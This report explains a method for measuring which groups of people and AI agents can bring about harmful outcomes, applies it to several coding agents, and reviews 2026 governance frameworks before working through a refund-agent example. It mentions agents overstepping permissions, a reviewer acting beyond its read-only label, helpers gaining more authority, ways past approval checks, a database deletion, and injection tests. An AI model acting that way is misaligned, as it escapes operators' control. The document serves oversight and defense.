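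## Measuring what an AI agent can do without anyone else's approval

A company can have a sandbox, written rules and an AI reviewer and still not know what its agent could do without anyone else's approval. The settings are a poor guide to this, because a rule that blocks one way of deleting a file may leave another way open. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) instead start from each outcome, such as the deletion of a file outside the project folder, and look for the smallest groups of people and AI systems that could cause it.

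### Three banks

Chen and colleagues explain the method with three imaginary banks in which a case handler wants to compensate a client. At the first, the handler has no access to payments, so the client gets nothing. At the second, the handler can pay the client directly. At the third, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so paying the client takes both.

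The outcome here is money arriving in the client's account. The request and the approval are only steps toward it. A group counts if it can bring about the outcome but could not if any one member were removed. If the handler can pay the client directly, the handler alone counts as a group. The handler and a colleague who only watches do not, because the handler could pay without the colleague.

The method needs a fixed list of N outcomes. If R of them are reachable by some group, the three measures are:

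system authority = R ÷ N

authority separation = (sum of m over the R reachable outcomes) ÷ R

a party's authority = (sum of 1/d over all N outcomes) ÷ N

Here m is the size of the smallest group that can reach an outcome, and d is the size of the smallest group in which that particular party is needed. A party that can act alone scores 1 for the outcome, a party that needs one partner scores 1/2, and a party that cannot help scores 0. In words, the measures are the share of outcomes the system can reach, the average number of parties each one needs, and how much each party can do. For the banks, with compensation as the only outcome on the list, they give:

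| Bank | System authority | Authority separation | Handler's authority | Reviewer's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler has no payment access | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
| Handler pays directly | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
| Handler requests, reviewer approves | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Requiring a reviewer halves the handler's authority without reducing what the bank can do.

In this scheme, only people and AI systems count as parties. A sandbox or fixed rule makes no decisions, so it affects the results only if it blocks a route or forces the agent to get someone's approval.

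### Codex and 599 outcomes

Chen and colleagues wrote a list of 599 outcomes, ranging from reading a credentials file to deploying software. They applied it to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They studied the source code of one version of each product and tested operations in simulated environments with invented data. They supplied approval whenever an operation needed it, because they wanted to know what a group could do if its members agreed.

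| Codex mode | Needs one party | Needs two | Unreachable | Average parties | Assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 318 | 279 | 2 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Asks the AI reviewer | 318 | 279 | 2 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Full access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "assistant" is the working agent. When Codex asks the user, 597 of the 599 outcomes are reachable, so system authority is 597/599, or 0.997. The other figures follow from the counts:

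authority separation = (318 + 2 × 279) ÷ 597 = 1.467

assistant's authority = (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.764

user's authority = (279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.233

Full access adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership, both in a session that is already running. But the share of outcomes the assistant can reach alone rises from 53 to 100 percent.

Removing the sandbox adds so little because, with approval, Codex could already do almost everything outside it. OpenAI describes the sandbox as the limit on what Codex can technically do, but it mainly limits what Codex can do without approval.

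Replacing the user with the AI reviewer changes neither the outcomes nor the average, because the method counts each as one party. However, the reviewer has more authority of its own (0.457) than the user it replaces (0.233). It can run commands to look things up, and Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that it could reach alone. Most involved only reading information, but 29 did not, even though the reviewer's permissions were labeled read-only. The label restricted file changes, but in one test the reviewer undid unsaved changes in a database through a connection that was already open. The assistant could also have reached all 134 outcomes alone, so the reviewer did not weaken the separation.

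Counting approval prompts would have overstated how many outcomes required a second party. For five outcomes, including installing a software package and encrypting a file, the usual command needed approval only because it used temporary or cached files outside the project. The assistant could do the same job without touching those files, and therefore without approval.

### A planning mode that restricts little

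OpenCode has a Build mode for ordinary work and a Plan mode in which the agent may not edit ordinary project files. This restriction did not reduce the number of reachable outcomes. The same 537 were reachable in both modes, the agent could reach all of them alone, and the user's authority was zero.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the file-editing tool but leaves the agent a shell, the interface for typing commands to the computer, which can also be used to change files. In July 2026, *Agents*, part of OpenCode's documentation, noted that Plan's shell commands "are not generally denied". The mode may still keep a cooperative agent from starting work before the user has agreed to a plan, but it is not an authority limit.

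Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, which does restrict the agent. It removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, a tool that a general rule denies is left off the list given to the model, so the model cannot request it. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor measure of its authority, because one shell can replace hundreds of specialized tools.

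Approval checks that look at the wording of a command are weaker than a sandbox. Chen and colleagues found ways past such checks in both Codex and OpenCode. Codex's sandbox still kept the assistant from deleting files outside the project without approval, but OpenCode had no sandbox. They reported the problem to the developers of both tools on September 25.

### An AI reviewer as a required party

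Gemini CLI's three other modes differ in how often they ask the user. Default asks before most changes, Auto-edit lets some edits through, and Yolo approves nearly everything automatically. Users can add an AI reviewer to any mode, which gives eight configurations:

| Mode | AI reviewer | Needs one party | Needs two | Needs three | Unreachable | Average parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
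| Default | Yes | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Auto-edit | No | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Auto-edit | Yes | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Yolo | No | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Yolo | Yes | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Plan | No | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Plan | Yes | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

Adding the reviewer never changes which outcomes are reachable. The reviewer's approval becomes necessary for all of them except 11 that Gemini CLI completes before the reviewer sees anything. The user's approval is still necessary wherever it was before. In Yolo mode, the assistant's authority falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer's is 0.450.

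A higher average doesn't always mean that a person is required more often, though. Yolo with the AI reviewer scores 1.993, which suggests stronger separation than the 1.857 of Default without it, but Yolo requires a person for only seven outcomes, while Default requires one for 473. An organization that wants a person to decide has to check who is in each group as well as the group's size.

### More agents, more copies of the same authority

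Adding a second agent creates a check only if the original agent can no longer act without the new one. If either agent can delete the company's database alone, the company now has two agents with the authority it meant to control in one. Chen and colleagues call dividing authority between agents "separation" and duplicating it "replication."

Dividing authority over an outcome between two agents gives each a score of 1/2, while duplicating it gives each a score of 1 and leaves the average number of parties at one. A hundred agents could all score 1, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

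Most of the helper agents in the three products had the same authority as the main assistant. A helper that Codex starts scored the same as the main assistant, 0.764 or 1.000 depending on the mode. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, scored 0.896, the same as the agent that writes the code. Gemini CLI gave some helpers less authority. Its general helper matched the assistant, but its code investigator could only read, so it scored 0.115 without the AI reviewer, and a helper that answers questions about the product scored zero.

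A helper can have authority that the agent above it lacks. In Plan mode, OpenCode's main agent could not use the file-editing tool, but it could start a Build helper that could. As of October, according to a newer version of OpenCode's *Agents*, a helper still uses its own permissions. Letting a helper do what the agent above it cannot goes against Bucci and Lu's rule that authority should shrink as it passes down a chain of delegation. A company can prevent this by restricting which helpers an agent may start, which OpenCode's settings allow.

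To see why duplication matters, suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance per year of trying to delete the customer database, by mistake or because of an attack.

| Arrangement | Chance of deletion per year |
|---|---|
| One agent can delete it alone | 1% |
| Any of ten agents can delete it alone | 9.6% |
| One agent proposes and another must approve, independent errors | 0.01% |
| One agent proposes and another must approve, error correlation 0.5 | 0.5% |

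The last two rows use the same 1 percent error rate for the approving agent. The 9.6 percent figure holds only if errors are independent. If the ten agents tended to fail together, the figure would be lower and duplicated authority would be somewhat less dangerous. But correlated errors also make divided authority much less protective.

### What the measures leave out

AuthorityLens measures what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. An agent that would never delete a database gets the same score as one that deletes a database every week, if both could do it without approval. Estimating the likelihood still requires the incident reports and failure rates from earlier cases.

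The 599 outcomes also count equally, however harmful they are. Sorting the lines of a text file counts as much as deploying software to customers, and 28 of the outcomes are text queries and calculations of that kind. The Codex average of 1.467 is therefore a poor measure of how well the company's database is protected. Chen and colleagues point out that users can assign their own weights.

The measures also don't depend on how well the reviewer judges. A reviewer that approved every request would count as much as one that never made a mistake, so the result for Codex would be the same even if its reviewer missed far more than the tenth of overreaching actions it missed in OpenAI's April test. Two copies of one model also count as two parties, no matter how similar their errors are.

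A related gap is influence between the parties, since an agent that can talk its reviewer into anything is in effect acting alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence which others. The map connects two agents if they share a resource or can exchange messages, and if the possible influence is above a threshold that the organization sets. It can show where agents could combine permissions that were meant to be separate, including across organizations. The threshold is a policy choice, so the result depends on how cautious the organization is.

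The researchers may also have missed a route. A missed route could make another outcome reachable or reduce the number of parties an outcome requires, but could not increase it. The true average for the 597 outcomes they found Codex could reach with approval might therefore be lower than 1.467 but not higher.

The results also depend on how Chen and colleagues set up the tests. They gave the agents whatever credentials and connections an outcome called for, so an agent in a company that withholds production credentials would reach fewer outcomes. They ran Gemini CLI without a sandbox. They measured versions from August 2026, which are already dated. For instance, OpenCode's July documentation for its new version lists no shell among the Explore agent's tools. Google had also begun replacing Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI was due to stop working for individual subscribers and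 free users on June 18, according to TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* (2026). Google promised continued support for business customers in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026).

### A short list of worst outcomes

An organization doesn't need 599 outcomes to use the method. Five or ten that would do it serious harm are probably more useful, since nobody has to wonder how to weigh them against sorting a text file. Here is an invented list for a small software company whose agent writes code, answers customers and pays suppliers:

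| Outcome | Smallest group now | Smallest group after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete the customer database within an hour | Agent | None |
| Send the customer list to an outsider | Agent | Agent and manager |
| Pay a new supplier | Agent and manager | Agent and manager |
| Put new code on the live service | Agent | Agent and programmer |
| Give customers more than $1,000 in a day, in any form | Agent | Agent and manager |

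The phrase "in any form" includes the refunds and store credit that rose in Anthropic's shop when discounts fell. Adding "within an hour" means that an agent can't achieve the outcome if deletion is subject to a 48-hour delay like Railway's. If the outcome were simply "delete the customer database", the delay would not change the result, because the agent could still start the deletion without anyone's agreement.

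The company then has to find every route to each outcome. For the customer list, that means checking email, file uploads, shell commands, any credentials the agent can find and any helpers it can start. If the agent can complete even one route alone, the table lists only the agent for that outcome, even if other routes require approval. The company should leave out what its staff can do without the agent. Otherwise every row would list a group of one, because the founder can presumably do all five things alone.

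Chen and colleagues confirmed their routes by trying them, and a company can do the same on a copy of its system with invented data. It should check the result itself, such as whether the file is gone, because a command can report success without doing anything. Failing to find a route doesn't prove that none exists, so "agent and manager" means only that nobody has yet found a way around the manager.

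With equal weights, the changes in the table reduce system authority from 1 to 0.8 and the agent's authority from 0.9 to 0.4, and they raise the average number of parties from 1.2 to 2. If the company gave the database 60 percent of the weight and the other outcomes 10 percent each, the agent's authority would fall from 0.95 to 0.2, because most of the original danger came from the database row. For a list this short, the rows are more informative than the averages. The company can start with the rows where the agent appears alone and consider whether to remove the route or require another party.

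An organization also has to repeat the measurement when the product changes. According to OpenCode's documentation in July, Build mode asked for approval before accessing anything outside the project folder. By October, the newer documentation listed that access as allowed by default.

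## Rules for granting an AI authority before it starts work

After a company lists the worst things its agent could do, it still has to decide which to forbid, who must approve the others, and how to revoke the agent's authority if something goes wrong. In 2026, three organizations published advice on making these decisions before an agent starts work.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for comment on June 10. The practices are for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Board published a final version on October 15, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Both versions have 12 practices, but the final one has more on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

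On January 22, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a government framework for any organization that deploys agents. The government updated it on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). (The *Singapore Consensus* is a separate document about research priorities.) The third proposal, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting company Capgemini, gives companies a template for recording what each agent may do.

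### What the three proposals ask for

| | Financial Stability Board | Singapore | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Clear boundaries on AI use | Limits on the agent's powers, set in advance | A written list for each agent |
| Human approval | Triggers based on risk | Human accountability at critical points | Checkpoints for actions with serious consequences |
| Owners | Clear responsibilities across the firm | People "meaningfully accountable" | A named owner for each of five decisions |
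| Monitoring and review | Testing and monitoring throughout use | Technical controls throughout the agent's life | Monitoring in use, and regular re-authorization |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The Forum calls its written record an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It covers the agent's task, what the agent may do, the controls on it, the evidence that it is ready, its owners and the schedule for renewing its authority. The agent must meet set requirements before it moves from design to deployment. The Forum also wants technical controls to enforce the limits, because without them the profile would only be a set of instructions.

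The Forum asks for a named person to be responsible for each of five decisions: what the agent's job is, how much authority it gets, whether its risks are acceptable, what happens when it reaches a serious decision, and whether to approve a major change. When Knight Capital's trading system malfunctioned, nobody at the firm had a clear procedure for what should happen when the system reached a serious decision.

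The Forum's "consequential events", which need checkpoints, include customer-facing interactions as well as significant legal, financial and security effects. A broad reading would cover every reply from a customer service agent, and a person who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) describes a narrower approach in the Board's final version, in which firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

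Agent identity means that a system can tell which agent is acting and on whose behalf. The Forum expects agents inside one company to use that company's existing logins and permissions. This works less well when agents from different companies deal with each other, because no single company controls all the logins. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organization governs every agent, several organizations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. At each step, more of the controls are outside the deploying company's reach. They list standards for agent identity among the areas that still need work.

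For shutdown, the Forum relies on human supervisors who step in when an agent reaches a limit. They also need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as disabling its login.

When several agents work together, the Forum authorizes them as one system, counting all the tools they share. This is sensible because one of OpenCode's agents could start a helper with more authority than its own. The Forum also recommends ordinary automation instead of an agent when people can specify every step in advance.

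### Who has to follow them

None of the three is mandatory. The Financial Stability Board says it does not intend its practices as an international standard, and that smaller firms and less risky uses may need only some of them. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they get from other companies.

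*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Skadden, predicts that the Board's voluntary practices will influence how regulators supervise financial firms. That influence would be weaker than a legal requirement such as the market access rule.

Binding rules for agents are developing slowly. According to a July working paper attached to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the Board's draft, American bank regulators revised their guidance on statistical models in April but left out generative and agentic AI, which banks are supposed to manage through their general risk controls. The European Union has postponed its main obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products.

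In the United States, six companies that make AI models or the chips for them have agreed to separate commitments. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The report also gives January 31, 2027, as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which was signed with President Trump on September 29. Its commitments are voluntary, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

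### Should another AI monitor the agent?

In its draft, the Board says firms may need a second AI to monitor their agents. GMA Network quotes its warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialize at great speed", and that an agent may depart from the firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* adds that people cannot continuously watch large numbers of agents. Some mistakes are also impossible to undo, so finding them later may not help.

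The final version includes an example from a large life insurance company. During testing, people manipulated the company's AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A second AI might have detected these attempts, but so might a fixed rule listing the systems each agent could enter.

GOLDAi, a company developing software for authorizing AI actions, argues that monitoring an agent's behavior does not establish who authorized its actions. For example, after a monitoring AI has watched an agent make 10,000 normal payments, the next payment could look just like them and still be unauthorized because the customer withdrew permission that morning.

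GOLDAi therefore wants a bank to make and record an explicit decision before any important action. The record would show who requested the action, under what authority, which rules and facts applied, and any conditions. An auditor could later reconstruct, without relying on the agent's explanation, why the bank allowed the action. The Board's draft already contains an example of this, in which an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and the bank's fraud team reviews each one before the bank uses it.

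The working paper by GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, requires human approvers to have the authority to decide, receive the relevant evidence, follow a defined process and leave a record. Someone who approves whatever the agent suggests does not count as an independent check.

The objection is right about what monitoring can establish, and the November tests of coding agents support it, since most unauthorized actions in those tests broke unstated rules. But a complete record of authorization can still be wrong. If an agent misreads an invoice and a fixed rule approves the amount the agent reports, the record will show proper authorization for the wrong amount. Sprung accepts that a bank has to validate facts that come from a model. A second AI can help by comparing the reported amount with the invoice.

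Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent on parts of the design. The paper shows that a working version can meet its own requirements but does not compare it with other systems. The Board's final list has no separate practice on explicit authorization, although the triggers for human approval partly cover it.

The financial industry was more worried that the Board would require too much review. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the Board not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. For less risky uses, it said, automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may work as well and be easier to sustain. It also asked the Board to keep the practices non-binding and to let firms use their existing risk controls instead of building separate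 ones for AI.

GFMA's members would have to pay for the extra reviews, so they have a financial interest in this answer. But the answer also fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

It is hard to decide which uses are less risky. GFMA gives internal productivity tools as an example, and a coding assistant would normally belong in that group. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was a coding assistant doing a routine task. A company should therefore judge an agent's risk by what it can access as well as by its intended job.

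### Delegation contracts

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes a "delegation contract" for each workflow in which an agent acts. The contract is an internal record, not a legal agreement. It states the agent's purpose, which systems it can use, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, how independent it is and when the company must renew the agent's authority.

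The record is this detailed because an agent can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. Holmström draws on a field experiment in which GPT-4 helped management consultants work faster and better on some tasks but made them less accurate on another. An agent that explains bills well may therefore be poor at deciding when to waive a fee, even though both tasks use the same screen and customer record.

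Holmström distinguishes three levels of independence, using customer billing as the example:

| Level | What the agent may do | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Prepare work for a person | Draft a reply that an employee sends |
| Conditional automation | Act when specified conditions hold | Send a standard reply if the records match |
| Delegated execution | Complete a narrow class of cases | Reply and close routine cases, but never waive a charge |

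Moving an agent up a level grants it new authority and needs its own evidence. Good performance as an adviser doesn't automatically qualify the agent to act. The company also reviews the contract after an incident, after a change to the model, the instructions, the billing policy or the connected systems, or when employees start overruling the agent more often or less often than before.

Holmström's contract makes it easier to find out what an agent may do, but the article does not test whether companies that use such a contract have fewer accidents.

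### A refund agent, from first list to shutdown

A hypothetical online kitchenware shop could apply these ideas to a refund agent. The shop gets about 25 refund requests a day. Twenty are for $50 or less and average $25, so small refunds total about $500 a day. The shop wants the agent to handle most of them.

The shop first lists everything the agent could do in this job, including actions it should never take, and then decides who or what controls each one.

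| Action | Limit | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders and messages | Only for the open case | Fixed rule |
| Reply to the customer | No promise of money before approval | Checker |
| Refund up to $50 | To the original payment card | Fixed rule, then checker |
| Refund more than $50 | No more than the customer paid | Employee |
| Give store credit | Same limits as a refund | Fixed rule, then checker |
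| Send a refund to a different account | Forbidden to the agent | Fixed rule |
| Handle hardship or suspected fraud | The agent only collects information | Employee |
| Change a limit | Forbidden to the agent | Finance manager |

Fixed rules cover anything the payment system can look up or count, such as the amount, the card and whether the customer has already had a refund. The checker handles questions of judgment, such as whether a customer's description of a broken pan fits the order and the delivery record. It can refer a case to an employee but cannot raise a limit. Employees handle larger sums and cases where the shop may want to make an exception.

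The fixed rule applies before the checker sees a refund, so one mistake by the checker can cost no more than $50.

An AI agent that issues refunds needs a limit on the total as well as on each refund. With only a limit of $50 per refund, a shop can lose $50,000 if a false claim that works once spreads online and the agent accepts it 1,000 times. The market access rule requires brokers to check each order against a limit on the total for the same reason.

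The shop therefore adds a cap of $1,000 a day, about twice the normal amount. Under the cap, the agent can pay only 20 of those $50 claims. When it reaches the cap, it pauses until an employee reviews the day's refunds. If it restarted automatically each morning, the shop could lose $30,000 in 30 days.

The $50 cap has to cover refunds and store credit together, since Anthropic's shop manager reduced discounts but allowed more refunds and store credit. The cap should also apply to the whole order, or the agent could refund a $400 mixer in eight payments of $50.

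The payment system must also count a refund as soon as it approves one, instead of waiting for the bank to complete it. Suppose the shop runs 20 copies of the agent and has already paid out $950 that day. If every copy reads that total at the same moment and then pays $50, the shop will have paid out $1,950. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the total and reserve the money in one step, so that only the first copy can pay out the last $50.

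A cap can also delay legitimate refunds. If a supplier sends a batch of faulty pans, honest customers will use up the $1,000 and the rest will have to wait. Someone could also make false claims early in the day to block everyone else's refunds. The finance manager needs to be able to raise the cap for a day, after checking why the shop reached it.

**Assigning people.** The head of customer service is responsible for the agent and its results. The finance manager controls the cap, because someone under pressure to keep customers happy might raise it too easily. Other employees approve refunds above $50, about five a day, and handle any the checker refers to them. They have time to read that many properly.

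The agent gets its own login, which can issue refunds to the original card and do nothing else in the payment system. If it used an employee's login, the records would not show whether the agent or the employee had made a refund, and the shop could not shut out the agent without also shutting out the employee. The shop also makes sure no broader login is stored where the agent could find it.

The shop tests the agent's judgment and the limits separately. To test judgment, it gives the agent 500 old requests and compares its decisions with those of experienced employees. It then tries to deceive the agent with forged messages from managers, photographs of somebody else's broken pan and instructions hidden in an attachment. If 300 varied attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 1 percent, though new kinds of attack could succeed more often.

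Testers check the limits by asking the payment system directly for a refund of $51, a second refund on the same order and a payment to a new account. They also send many refund requests at once when the total is just below the cap. The agent might make a few errors of judgment and still be useful, but the system should reject all of these requests. If it pays even one, the shop should fix the system before the agent starts.

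The agent starts at Holmström's advisory level. For four weeks, it drafts 20 decisions a day on small refunds, and employees make the payments. Suppose employees correct 14 of the 560 drafts, and 12 of the 14 involve damaged goods. The overall error rate of 2.5 percent would hide this difference, but with errors counted by type of claim, the shop could let the agent pay refunds for late deliveries on its own while employees continue to handle damage claims.

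Each week an employee checks a random sample of 50 of the roughly 140 small refunds. The sample needs to be random because customers complain when they don't get a refund but rarely when they get one they shouldn't have. Sampling can also catch fraud that stays below the cap. An extra $400 a day in false claims would bring the daily total to only $900 but would cost the shop $12,000 in 30 days.

The agent's authority expires after six months unless the owner and the finance manager renew it. They review it sooner if the shop changes the model, the refund policy or the tools the agent can use. If they forget to renew it, the agent stops, which is inconvenient but safer than letting it continue under rules nobody has checked.

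**Revoking.** Any customer service supervisor can stop the agent immediately by disabling its login in the payment system. The shop also cancels pending refunds and disables any helper agents. Telling the agent to stop would not be enough, just as Luna's message to its employee did not block the company card. Only the owner and the finance manager together can restart the agent, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

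The shop should practice shutting down the agent and have employees ready to take over refunds. Otherwise, a supervisor who suspects a problem may hesitate to stop the agent for fear of leaving customers without an answer.

### What organizations do now

The Forum's working group found that organizations understood what an agent could do but had trouble defining what it should be allowed to do. The group's members were already interested in the subject, so other organizations may well be further behind.

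Drawing on surveys and discussions with the industry, the Financial Stability Board reports that banks are rapidly adopting AI for operations and risk management but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing businesses. Sprung describes a system for investigating financial crime that Anthropic and the technology company FIS are developing with two banks. One of them, Amalgamated Bank, said its investigators would keep the authority to decide on reports of suspicious activity. This comes from an announcement about a pilot, so it shows the bank's plan but not how well the arrangement works.

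For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, defense, telecommunications and government. The practitioners described widely varying practices. At a retail bank, AI makes suggestions and a person approves them. A telecommunications architect wants one AI system to write a program and another to write the guardrails that restrict it, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own code. In one government ministry, 94 percent of staff use generative AI every day, but officials are still writing the policies for it.

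One engineer recalled that colleagues had extended what an autonomous underwater vehicle could do on its own without repeating its normal series of trials. During a test in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. This is one person's recollection, and an underwater vehicle differs from an office agent, but the incident illustrates why Holmström treats each increase in independence as a new decision and why a shutdown should not depend on the system that has failed.

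Bosch and colleagues hypothesize, for others to test, that trouble is more likely when an organization gives AI more authority than its other safeguards can support. They chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common any practice is.

Written rules also aren't always enforced, as Yan's study of instruction files showed. A survey that covered only whether an organization had rules for its agents would not show whether it enforced them.

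This evidence shows adoption but doesn't measure whether organizations that adopt these practices suffer less harm. Organizations that write careful rules may also hire better engineers or choose safer tasks, so simply comparing them with others would be misleading. A retailer with 40 shops could run a fairer test by randomly choosing 20 to start with a daily cap and regular reviews, while the other 20 kept their existing limits for three months. It could then compare wrongly paid refunds, wrongly refused customers and staff time between the two groups. Large losses are rare, so the test might miss any effect on them, but it could show whether the new rules reduced ordinary mistakes and how much staff time they required.
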